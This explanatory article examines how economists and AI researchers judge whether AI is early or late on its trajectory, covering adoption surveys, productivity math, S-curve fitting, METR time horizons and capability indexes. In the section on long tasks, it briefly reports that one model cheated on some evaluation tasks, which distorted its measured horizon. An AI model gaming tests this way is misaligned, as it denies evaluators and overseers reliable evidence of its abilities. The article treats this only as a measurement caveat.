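# How forecasters judge where AI development stands on its trajectory

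## What does it mean to call AI early or late?

Analysts, central bankers and company executives often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as still early, taking off, or near its limits. Such a judgment places AI on a curve of how some quantity changes over time, and it usually carries a prediction. Someone who calls AI early, for example, expects most of the change to come later. Most of the recent judgments concern generative AI, which includes systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that produce text, computer code or images on request.

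Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that generative AI reached about 53% adoption within three years of its arrival on the mass market, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Yet in November 2026, four economists on the staff of the US Federal Reserve wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us" (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026).

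Both can be right because they concern different things. The Stanford figure measures how many people use generative AI, whether at work or at home, and comes from a survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Carollo and colleagues were writing about the labor market, where they saw some effect on workers early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. Every adult in a country could use a chatbot, for example to find recipes, without any change in employment.

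### Three curves

It helps to distinguish three curves, each plotted over time. The ability curve shows what AI systems can do, as measured by tests. The adoption curve shows how many people or firms use AI. The impact curve shows AI's effect on output, productivity and jobs.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) group the public statistics in much the same way: capabilities and costs, firm investment and adoption, and productivity and labor. They write that a technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it broadly, and only then do gains appear in national productivity figures. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan matches each stage with its own measure. Benchmarks (standard tests) track new methods, experiments test how much products help their users,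 surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the later period in which people adapt to the technology.

AI can be far along the ability curve but barely started on the impact curve because several things have to happen in between. A test of ability shows that a system can do a task, but not whether using it is worth the money. Soto and colleagues point to the cost of running the model each time and the cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems. The second cost is often high, and no public statistic records it directly.

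Breadth of use, the share of people or firms that use AI at all, also differs from depth, how much of their work it does. Narayanan notes that 40% of US adults use AI, but that it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, which he calculates would raise output per hour by less than 1%. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed US executives and likewise found adoption "widespread but shallow".

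Even deep use of AI may not raise a firm's output by much. If programmers write code 10% faster but the same few people must still review it, the code waits in a longer queue. Firms need time to find good uses, train people and rearrange work around the tool. For this reason, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, cautions against reading fast adoption as an immediate transformation of productivity.

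In the Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues say AI is already speeding up research, citing the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But they judge that AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy has so far been small.

Part of the impact curve rises before adoption does. Building a data center adds to gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, before anyone uses the computers inside. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, although imports of equipment offset much of this contribution in some quarters. A forecaster who reports that AI is "already in the GDP figures" may mean only this investment.

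People who talk about stages usually have an S-curve in mind, where growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula for this curve is the logistic function. "Early" means the flat stretch at the bottom, and "late" means the approach to the ceiling. The shape fits adoption fairly well because a population eventually runs out of new users. Abilities and economic effects need not follow it. St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem explained in his 2026 speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that measured productivity may even fall at first, because firms spend on software, training and new processes before they get the extra output. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

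### Productivity, levels and growth

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is harder to picture, because it is a remainder: the growth in output that added labor and capital do not explain. Better technology raises it, and so do better management and economies of scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook, links the two measures roughly as follows:

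growth in labor productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labor's share × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce)

If capital's share of income is 40% and firms increase capital per hour worked by 3%, labor productivity rises by 1.2% even if total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't change. Data centers and chips are capital, so heavy spending on AI can raise output per hour before anyone has found a better way of working.

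Both measures usually appear as growth rates, where it is easy to confuse percent with percentage points. If growth goes from 2% a year to 3%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 50 percent. Careful researchers make this mistake too. Stanford HAI reports that South Korea's adoption rate rose 4.8%, from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second. The rate rose 4.8 percentage points, or about 19%.

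A more consequential distinction is between a level effect, a one-time rise in output, and a growth effect, a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a level effect. It let people see better at work and have fewer accidents, so output per hour grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, growth returned to its old rate, but output per hour stayed permanently higher than it would have been without the light bulb.

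The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into current, made new factory layouts possible and kept improving, so its gains overlapped. It is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The microscope made research itself more productive, which by this account can keep growth higher for even longer.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They add that the current productivity trend already includes the fading benefits of earlier information technology, so growth will pick up only if AI more than replaces them. Forecasts often leave out this condition.

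An example shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose output per hour is 100 today and would grow by 2% a year without AI. In one case, AI brings a single gain of 10%, spread evenly over ten years. In the other, it permanently adds one percentage point to annual growth.

| Years from now | Without AI | One-time 10% gain | One extra point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
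| 20 | 149 | 163 | 181 |
| 30 | 181 | 199 | 243 |

During the first decade, growth runs at 2.98% a year in one case and 3% in the other, a difference too small for any statistician to detect. Real estimates have the same ambiguity. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) cited a study in which AI adds between 0.3 and 0.9 of a percentage point to annual TFP growth over the next decade. That would make the level of TFP roughly 3 to 9% higher after ten years, but it leaves open what happens to growth afterward.

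### What a claim about a stage needs

Calling AI early or late requires a quantity to measure, a starting date and an assumed endpoint. People often state only the quantity and leave the listener to guess the rest.

Even estimates of adoption can vary with the data used. In the same chapter as its 53% figure, Stanford HAI puts US adoption at 28.3%, using estimates from Microsoft instead of the household survey. The comparison with the personal computer also depends on which uses are counted. Generative AI spread faster when all uses are included, but Barr cites research in which its use at work spread about as fast as that of computers.

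How old AI is depends on the starting date. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off in 2012, when such a network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Counted from these dates, the technology is fourteen, nine or four years old in December 2026. Stanford's 53% in three years becomes 53% in eight years if counted from the transformer, and in thirteen if counted from deep learning.

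2022 is a sensible start date for counting ordinary users, since most people had no such product before then. Stanford HAI likewise dates the computer from the IBM PC in 1981 and the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995. But 2022 is a much less suitable start date for tracking the models' abilities, because researchers had been improving them for years before the public saw one.

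On February 17, 2026, two Federal Reserve officials judged AI's progress from different starting points. In New York, Barr counted from ChatGPT and placed the economy in the "very early stages" of generative AI's spread. In San Jose, Mary Daly counted from the neural-network research of the 1940s and 1950s. Her speech, published by the San Francisco Fed as *The AI Moment?* (2026), recalled that electricity took nearly 100 years to get from Michael Faraday's experiments to faster productivity growth. She said AI might take similarly long, "but we are already well into it". A century counted from 1950 ends in 2050, while one counted from ChatGPT ends in 2122. The two judgments are compatible because Barr was dating the spread of a product and Daly the development of a whole field.

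The endpoint is the hardest of the three to supply. Adoption at least has an upper limit of 100%, though the true ceiling may be lower. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts use at 61.8% of working-age adults in the second quarter of 2026, the newest result from the survey behind Stanford's figure. The spread of generative AI is therefore 62% complete if everyone ends up using it, or 77% complete if a fifth of adults never do.

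The possible endpoints of the impact curve lie much further apart. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, presents three scenarios for the United States in which GDP by 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to them. If AI had raised GDP by 0.5% so far, that would be almost a third of the way to the 2030 figure in the mildest scenario, but less than a fiftieth of the way in the most extreme.

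The small effects on jobs seen so far are consistent with a future in which AI changes little and, as Korinek and colleagues point out, equally consistent with the very beginning of an upheaval. Similarly, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about human-level AI, says the missing productivity gains could reflect either slow integration or the bottom of a J-curve. Calling AI "still early" because its effects are small therefore assumes that large ones are coming.

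### An economic forecast is a joint forecast

A forecast of AI's economic effects has to cover all three curves: what the systems will be able to do, how widely they will spread, and what effects they will have where people use them. Korinek and colleagues treat these as separate inputs, including the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely it is used for those tasks, and the gain on each task.

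Very roughly, AI's effect on economic output is the product of three inputs. If AI can help with 40% of the economy's work, firms use it for half of that work, and the gain there is 25%, output rises by about 5%. If all three numbers were half as large, none would look absurd, but output would rise by only about 0.6%. Forecasters who differ modestly on each input can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

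The inputs also affect each other. Better and cheaper models attract more users, and adoption may in turn affect abilities. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. If so, slow adoption would hold back abilities. In Barr's three scenarios, abilities and adoption mostly move together, either advancing gradually, racing ahead or stalling. But he also allows for a mixed outcome in which abilities stall and AI still becomes as common as email, widely useful but not revolutionary.

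A GDP forecast is hard to learn from afterwards because different developments in AI can produce the same result. A predicted 2% gain could come true because the models stopped improving but everyone made good use of them, or because they improved enormously but most firms hardly used them.

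## Can early data show where an S-curve will level off?

Anyone who places AI near the bottom or the top of an S-curve is assuming a ceiling. The usual way to estimate one is to fit a logistic function to the data so far and see where it flattens:

share = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - m)))

Here t is time, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The growth rate r sets how fast the share grows at the start. With r = 0.5 a year, the share initially grows by about 65% a year. The midpoint m, which statisticians also call the inflection point, is the date when the share reaches half of K and the curve is steepest.

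Suppose two technologies both have r = 0.5. Everyone eventually adopts the first, which reaches its midpoint in year 10. Only half the population ever adopts the second, which reaches its midpoint in year 8.6.

| Year | Ceiling 100%, midpoint year 10 | Ceiling 50%, midpoint year 8.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 27% | 21% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 14 | 88% | 47% |

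In year 6 the gap is 1.2 percentage points. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about two points at that level, which is too large to distinguish the curves reliably. Eight years later, one technology has almost twice as many users as the other.

The algebra shows why. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula is approximately

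share ≈ K × exp(-rm) × exp(rt)

This is exponential growth at rate r. Forecasters can estimate r and the starting level, K × exp(-rm), from early data, but not the ceiling K and the midpoint m separately. Halving the ceiling gives the same starting level if the midpoint comes 1.4 years earlier, which is why the second curve has its midpoint at 8.6.

The only sign of the ceiling in early data is a slight slowdown in growth. The share's proportional growth rate is r × (1 - share/K). In year 4 this rate is 0.48 for one technology and 0.45 for the other, and a forecaster would have to detect that difference in noisy figures.

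Real growth may not follow the logistic formula. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Even unlimited perfect data from below that point would give no indication of where such a curve levels off. Similarly, a new product's first users are enthusiasts, and if the rest of the market behaves differently, early sales figures contain no information about it.

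### How far off the fits are

Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. For a true ceiling of 50%, the estimate might fall anywhere between 40% and 60%.

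That is a fairly good result, but it is hard to use because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve.

The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data permit. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and usually keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of US Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he considered within the expected error. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, repeats the warning about low ceilings and notes that some specialists don't trust any ceiling estimate made before the curve's midpoint.

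Fits tend to misplace the midpoint too. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve as each batch of cases came in. Until the true midpoint, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast. If an S-curve fitted to a growing series shows growth peaking about now, that result may only reflect this bias.

Forecasters have predicted peaks too early in real cases. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with about 14 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high. Forecasters also said for decades that world oil production was about to peak, while production kept rising.

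Forecasters can estimate where an S-curve will level off much more easily when they already know its upper limit. Adoption cannot pass 100%, so the 61.8% that Bick and colleagues report is already more than half of any possible ceiling. Breadth of use is therefore the AI curve best suited to a logistic fit.

### Extending the trend instead

A forecaster can also extend the recent trend without estimating a ceiling. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each technology, they took the average yearly percentage change over the five years before a past date and projected it forward from that date. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

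In their model, cost changes each year by the trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of cost, grows roughly in proportion to

a + a²/n

where a is the number of years ahead and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend. With n = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. Taking square roots, the typical error is about five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty.

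The actual errors grew at about this pace, although Farmer and Lafond had to allow for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Over the longest forecasts, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. They then used 33 years of data to forecast that the price of solar panels would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

This is encouraging for people who extrapolate, but the test somewhat favored them. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. They also studied costs, and a steady fall in a technology's cost doesn't show that its abilities will keep growing.

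### Fits to AI test results

The most debated data of this kind for AI come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests AI models. It reports each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In 2025 METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months.

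Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's midpoint was June 6, 2025, which would mean the fastest progress was already over. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to its earlier data and put the midpoint far in the future.

The logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favors the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, where the few newest models outweigh all the rest, and then scored both curves on that same measure. Their curve also has three adjustable parameters, one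 more than METR's.

Another reason for caution is that the midpoint falls five months before the last data point, about where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fit to put it whether or not growth was slowing. Ge and colleagues write that "it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone," and they don't claim to have shown that a plateau is coming.

Exponential fits can be just as uninformative about the ceiling. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects task length to the end of 2030 using the ten of the 32 models in METR's data that have "gpt" in their names. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. A straight line can't level off, so this method would project continued exponential growth even if a ceiling were close.

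Even the data points are uncertain, because each horizon is an estimate from a statistical model of which tasks an AI system solved. Ge and colleagues, like METR, treated these estimates as exact when they fitted their curves over time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an October reanalysis, includes an alternative model that predicts success on the tasks better than METR's baseline does.

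The data through 2025 cannot show whether the curve is exponential or S-shaped, but later data can test particular forecasts. Ge and colleagues also built a more elaborate S-shaped model, whose projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flatten while METR's keep climbing. If time horizons keep growing exponentially after that date, this S-curve is wrong, but one with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint could still be right.

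### A run of S-curves

Growth can look exponential for a long time even if every method behind it levels off. Suppose a new training method raises ability tenfold over three years and then yields no further gains, but a second method immediately does the same, followed by a third. Ability reaches 10 times its starting level in year 3, 100 times in year 6 and 1,000 times in year 9. On a logarithmic scale, the three steps look roughly like a straight line. If there is no fourth method, growth stops in year 9, and forecasters could not have predicted this from the earlier data.

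This works only if the gains multiply. If each method added the same amount, the total would rise in a straight line on an ordinary scale, and its percentage growth rate would fall.

In their elaborate model, Ge and colleagues treat ability as the product of two S-curves. One is for the base language model, which improves with more data and greater size. The other is for reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. They estimate that the base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would do so in June 2026, half a year after their data end.

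They also prove that when any fixed number of evenly spaced S-curves are multiplied together, growth is exponential before the first midpoint, then its rate falls as each component passes its midpoint, and the total levels off after the last one. A steady exponential therefore needs a continuing supply of new methods. METR's forecast in effect assumes that this supply will last, as it has so far, while Ge and colleagues' forecast of a plateau assumes that nothing on the scale of reasoning will follow. They say that choosing between these assumptions takes knowledge of the field and can't be done by fitting a curve.

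### Tests that stop at 100%

An S-curve can also result from how a test is scored. Many AI tests report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which cannot exceed 100 however capable the models become.

In a simple version of METR's statistical model, an AI model with time horizon h solves a task of length t with probability h / (h + t). Suppose a test consists entirely of one-hour tasks, and the horizon doubles every seven months without slowing down.

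| Months from start | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 14 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 28 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 42 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 56 | 16 hours | 94% |
| 70 | 64 hours | 98% |

The scores follow a logistic function exactly. They rise by 30 points between months 28 and 42 but by only 4 between months 56 and 70, though the horizon quadruples in both periods. The rise slows because the test has few questions left that AI can't answer, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that AI was reaching its limits. METR introduced the time horizon partly to avoid this problem, since a horizon has no upper bound.

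### Gartner's hype cycle

Business commentators often place AI on a different curve, the hype cycle, which tracks expectations over time. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced it in 1995. Expectations rise from an Innovation Trigger, such as a product launch, to a Peak of Inflated Expectations. They drop into a Trough of Disillusionment when early users report poor performance and low returns, then climb a Slope of Enlightenment as companies learn what the technology is good for. The last phase is the Plateau of Productivity, when mainstream adoption takes off.

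Gartner put generative AI in the Trough of Disillusionment in 2025 (BigDATAwire, 2025). According to Stanford HAI, about half of US adults were using it that year. A technology can evidently be in the trough while its adoption is rising fast.

The 2026 editions plot different kinds of generative AI separately. The generative AI edition covers 30 technologies, none of which had reached the plateau, according to Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today. Applications such as coding assistants were on the Slope of Enlightenment. According to Gartner's July summary, *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), large language models are the most mature technology, and virtual assistants like ChatGPT should reach the plateau "soon".

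Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Only 17% of organizations had deployed them. In *The Latest Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (October 2026), Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. That forecast is much easier to check than a position on the curve, because it gives a number and a date, whereas Gartner itself decides when a technology has moved.

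Gartner's hype cycle describes past technologies poorly. In August 2024 The Economist traced a range of breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence, from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many spread without a period of disappointment. Of those that did go through one, about six in ten never recovered. In 2016 Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's cycles from 2000 onward and found that few technologies followed the curve and that Gartner had missed most of the important ones in their early years.

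Gartner's *Hype Cycle Abstract* describes the cycle as an "objective map" that helps companies avoid adopting a technology too early or "giving up too soon". But if The Economist's estimate is right, a company that waited for a technology to climb out of the trough instead of giving up would have been disappointed more often than not.

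## How is progress in AI's abilities measured?

AI ability has no natural unit, unlike adoption, which can be counted in people or firms. Anyone who plots ability over time therefore has to construct a scale, and the choice of scale affects how fast AI appears to be improving. Researchers mainly use the length of tasks that models can complete, indexes that combine many tests, classifications by level of ability, and trials on real work.

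### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in human working time. METR starts with software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. It times engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. AI models then attempt each task several times on their own, and METR counts only whether they succeed, not how long they take.

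METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* writes as

log(p / (1 - p)) = α - β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes humans t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4.8 and β = 0.6, that is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same model has an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 52 minutes, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model reliably completes four-hour tasks.

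METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), an update with more tasks, still puts the doubling time since 2019 at seven months (196 days), as METR did in 2025. But it gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and only 89 days since 2024.

METR published the newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold when the horizon doubles every seven months. The continued growth also counts against the S-curve of Ge and colleagues that was due to flatten after July 2026.

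### Running out of long tasks

METR can estimate a horizon well only if it has enough tasks of about that length. Its January suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long.

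Cheating makes the figures even less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizon as about 11 hours if METR counts them as failures, 71 if it excludes them, and more than 270 if it counts them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Its November update added much longer tasks.

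The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong in November 2026 (ErnestScribbler, 2026), recalculated both while allowing for errors in the times humans took on the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Doubling every human time would double every horizon but leave the ratios between models, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged. An uneven error would affect the doubling time more. For example, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check with the published data.

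The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to its January task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. In the data behind *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models moved through this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour. This may explain part of the growth in those two years.

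### Joining many tests on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a set of methods that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. The basic formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(C - D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 0.1. A model that scores 73% on a test of difficulty 150 has an ability of 160. If the same model scores 27% on a harder test, that test has a difficulty of 170. A newer model that takes only the harder test and scores 50% then has an ability of 170, so Epoch can compare the two models without giving them the same tests. In practice, Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together.

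In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On math tests alone, Astra scored 170, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A model's score can also change without any change in the model. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October, compared with Lee's 164.

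Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models. But measuring acceleration requires a scale on which every point represents the same amount of progress, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no such scale. Each extra point on Epoch's index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by a fixed amount, but that doesn't make every point equally useful or equally hard to achieve. The choice of scale also matters for METR's horizons, whose growth looks steady on a logarithmic scale and ever faster on an ordinary one.

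An index also needs new tests, because models come to answer nearly all the questions on old ones correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts in many fields, was meant to stay difficult for longer. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Unlike the early 2025 models, Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much the models themselves improved.

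Whether a test looks exhausted can depend on the tools the model is given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar games. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 also measured 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful set of tools. The same model scored 63% with the test's standard setup, Fortune (2026) reported.

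### The falling cost of a given score

A test can still be informative after the best models have mastered it, because researchers can track how much it costs other models to reach the same score. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

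That is a 750-fold drop, whereas a decline of 13-fold a year would be a drop of about 47-fold in 18 months. The rate evidently varies widely with the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.23-fold a year on one set of competition math problems, 24.5-fold on another, and between 10-fold and 1,000-fold across several levels of performance.

Cost figures are useful for forecasting adoption, since a firm may be able to afford next year what is too expensive now. But they concern abilities that AI already has. The newest abilities may remain expensive, so customers who always switch to the best model may not see their bills fall.

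### Levels of ability

Some researchers instead define a series of levels, often ending at or beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define five levels above "No AI" by comparing AI systems with people. The third column of the table below shows how far apart the levels would be if human skill followed a bell curve.

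| Level | Performance | Standard deviations above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Not defined |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | 0 |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | 1.3 |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | 2.3 |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | No upper limit |

The steps from Competent to Expert and from Expert to Virtuoso are fairly even by this measure, but the levels at either end are much wider. A system could improve from slightly better than an unskilled person to slightly worse than the median professional and still be rated Emerging. Morris and colleagues rate general systems separately from narrow ones, which do only one kind of task. In 2023 they rated the chess program Stockfish as a Superhuman narrow system and ChatGPT as Emerging AGI.

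The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI separately in nine areas, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and handling objects. Each area has five levels, the top one close to full human ability, and the first ratings put AI at level 2 or 3 in every area. The levels are ranked using descriptions written by experts, but the distance between them isn't measured, so going from level 3 to level 4 in language could take one year or ten.

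*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI models a single percentage score, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, scored 57%. A straight line through the two scores would reach 100% in early 2029.

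That projection assumes that the remaining 43 points are as easy to gain as the last 30. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and nobody can tell from the other scores how long this will take to fix. The total also depends on the choice to weight the ten scores equally and add them. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would have given GPT-5 a total of zero.

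All these ratings predate the models of 2026, and each scheme's designers chose its endpoint. A different endpoint gives a different answer. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. His definition excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and he notes that it leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

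### Real work

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to test models on work that people are paid to do. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

In the first GDPval results, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's on just under half of the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 reached about 71%. But GDPval gives the model complete instructions and all the necessary files, while in a real job, finding out what the client wants can be much of the work. A model that beats an expert on most tasks may also make disastrous mistakes on the others.

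The choice of occupations is also controversial. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. Their test covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for tracking the best models, but GDPval's broad selection is more useful for forecasting GDP, because slow progress in large sectors holds back total GDP.

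Epoch AI set a stricter standard by giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results as it would an employee's. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be willing to hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks in October 2026, and the top two averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

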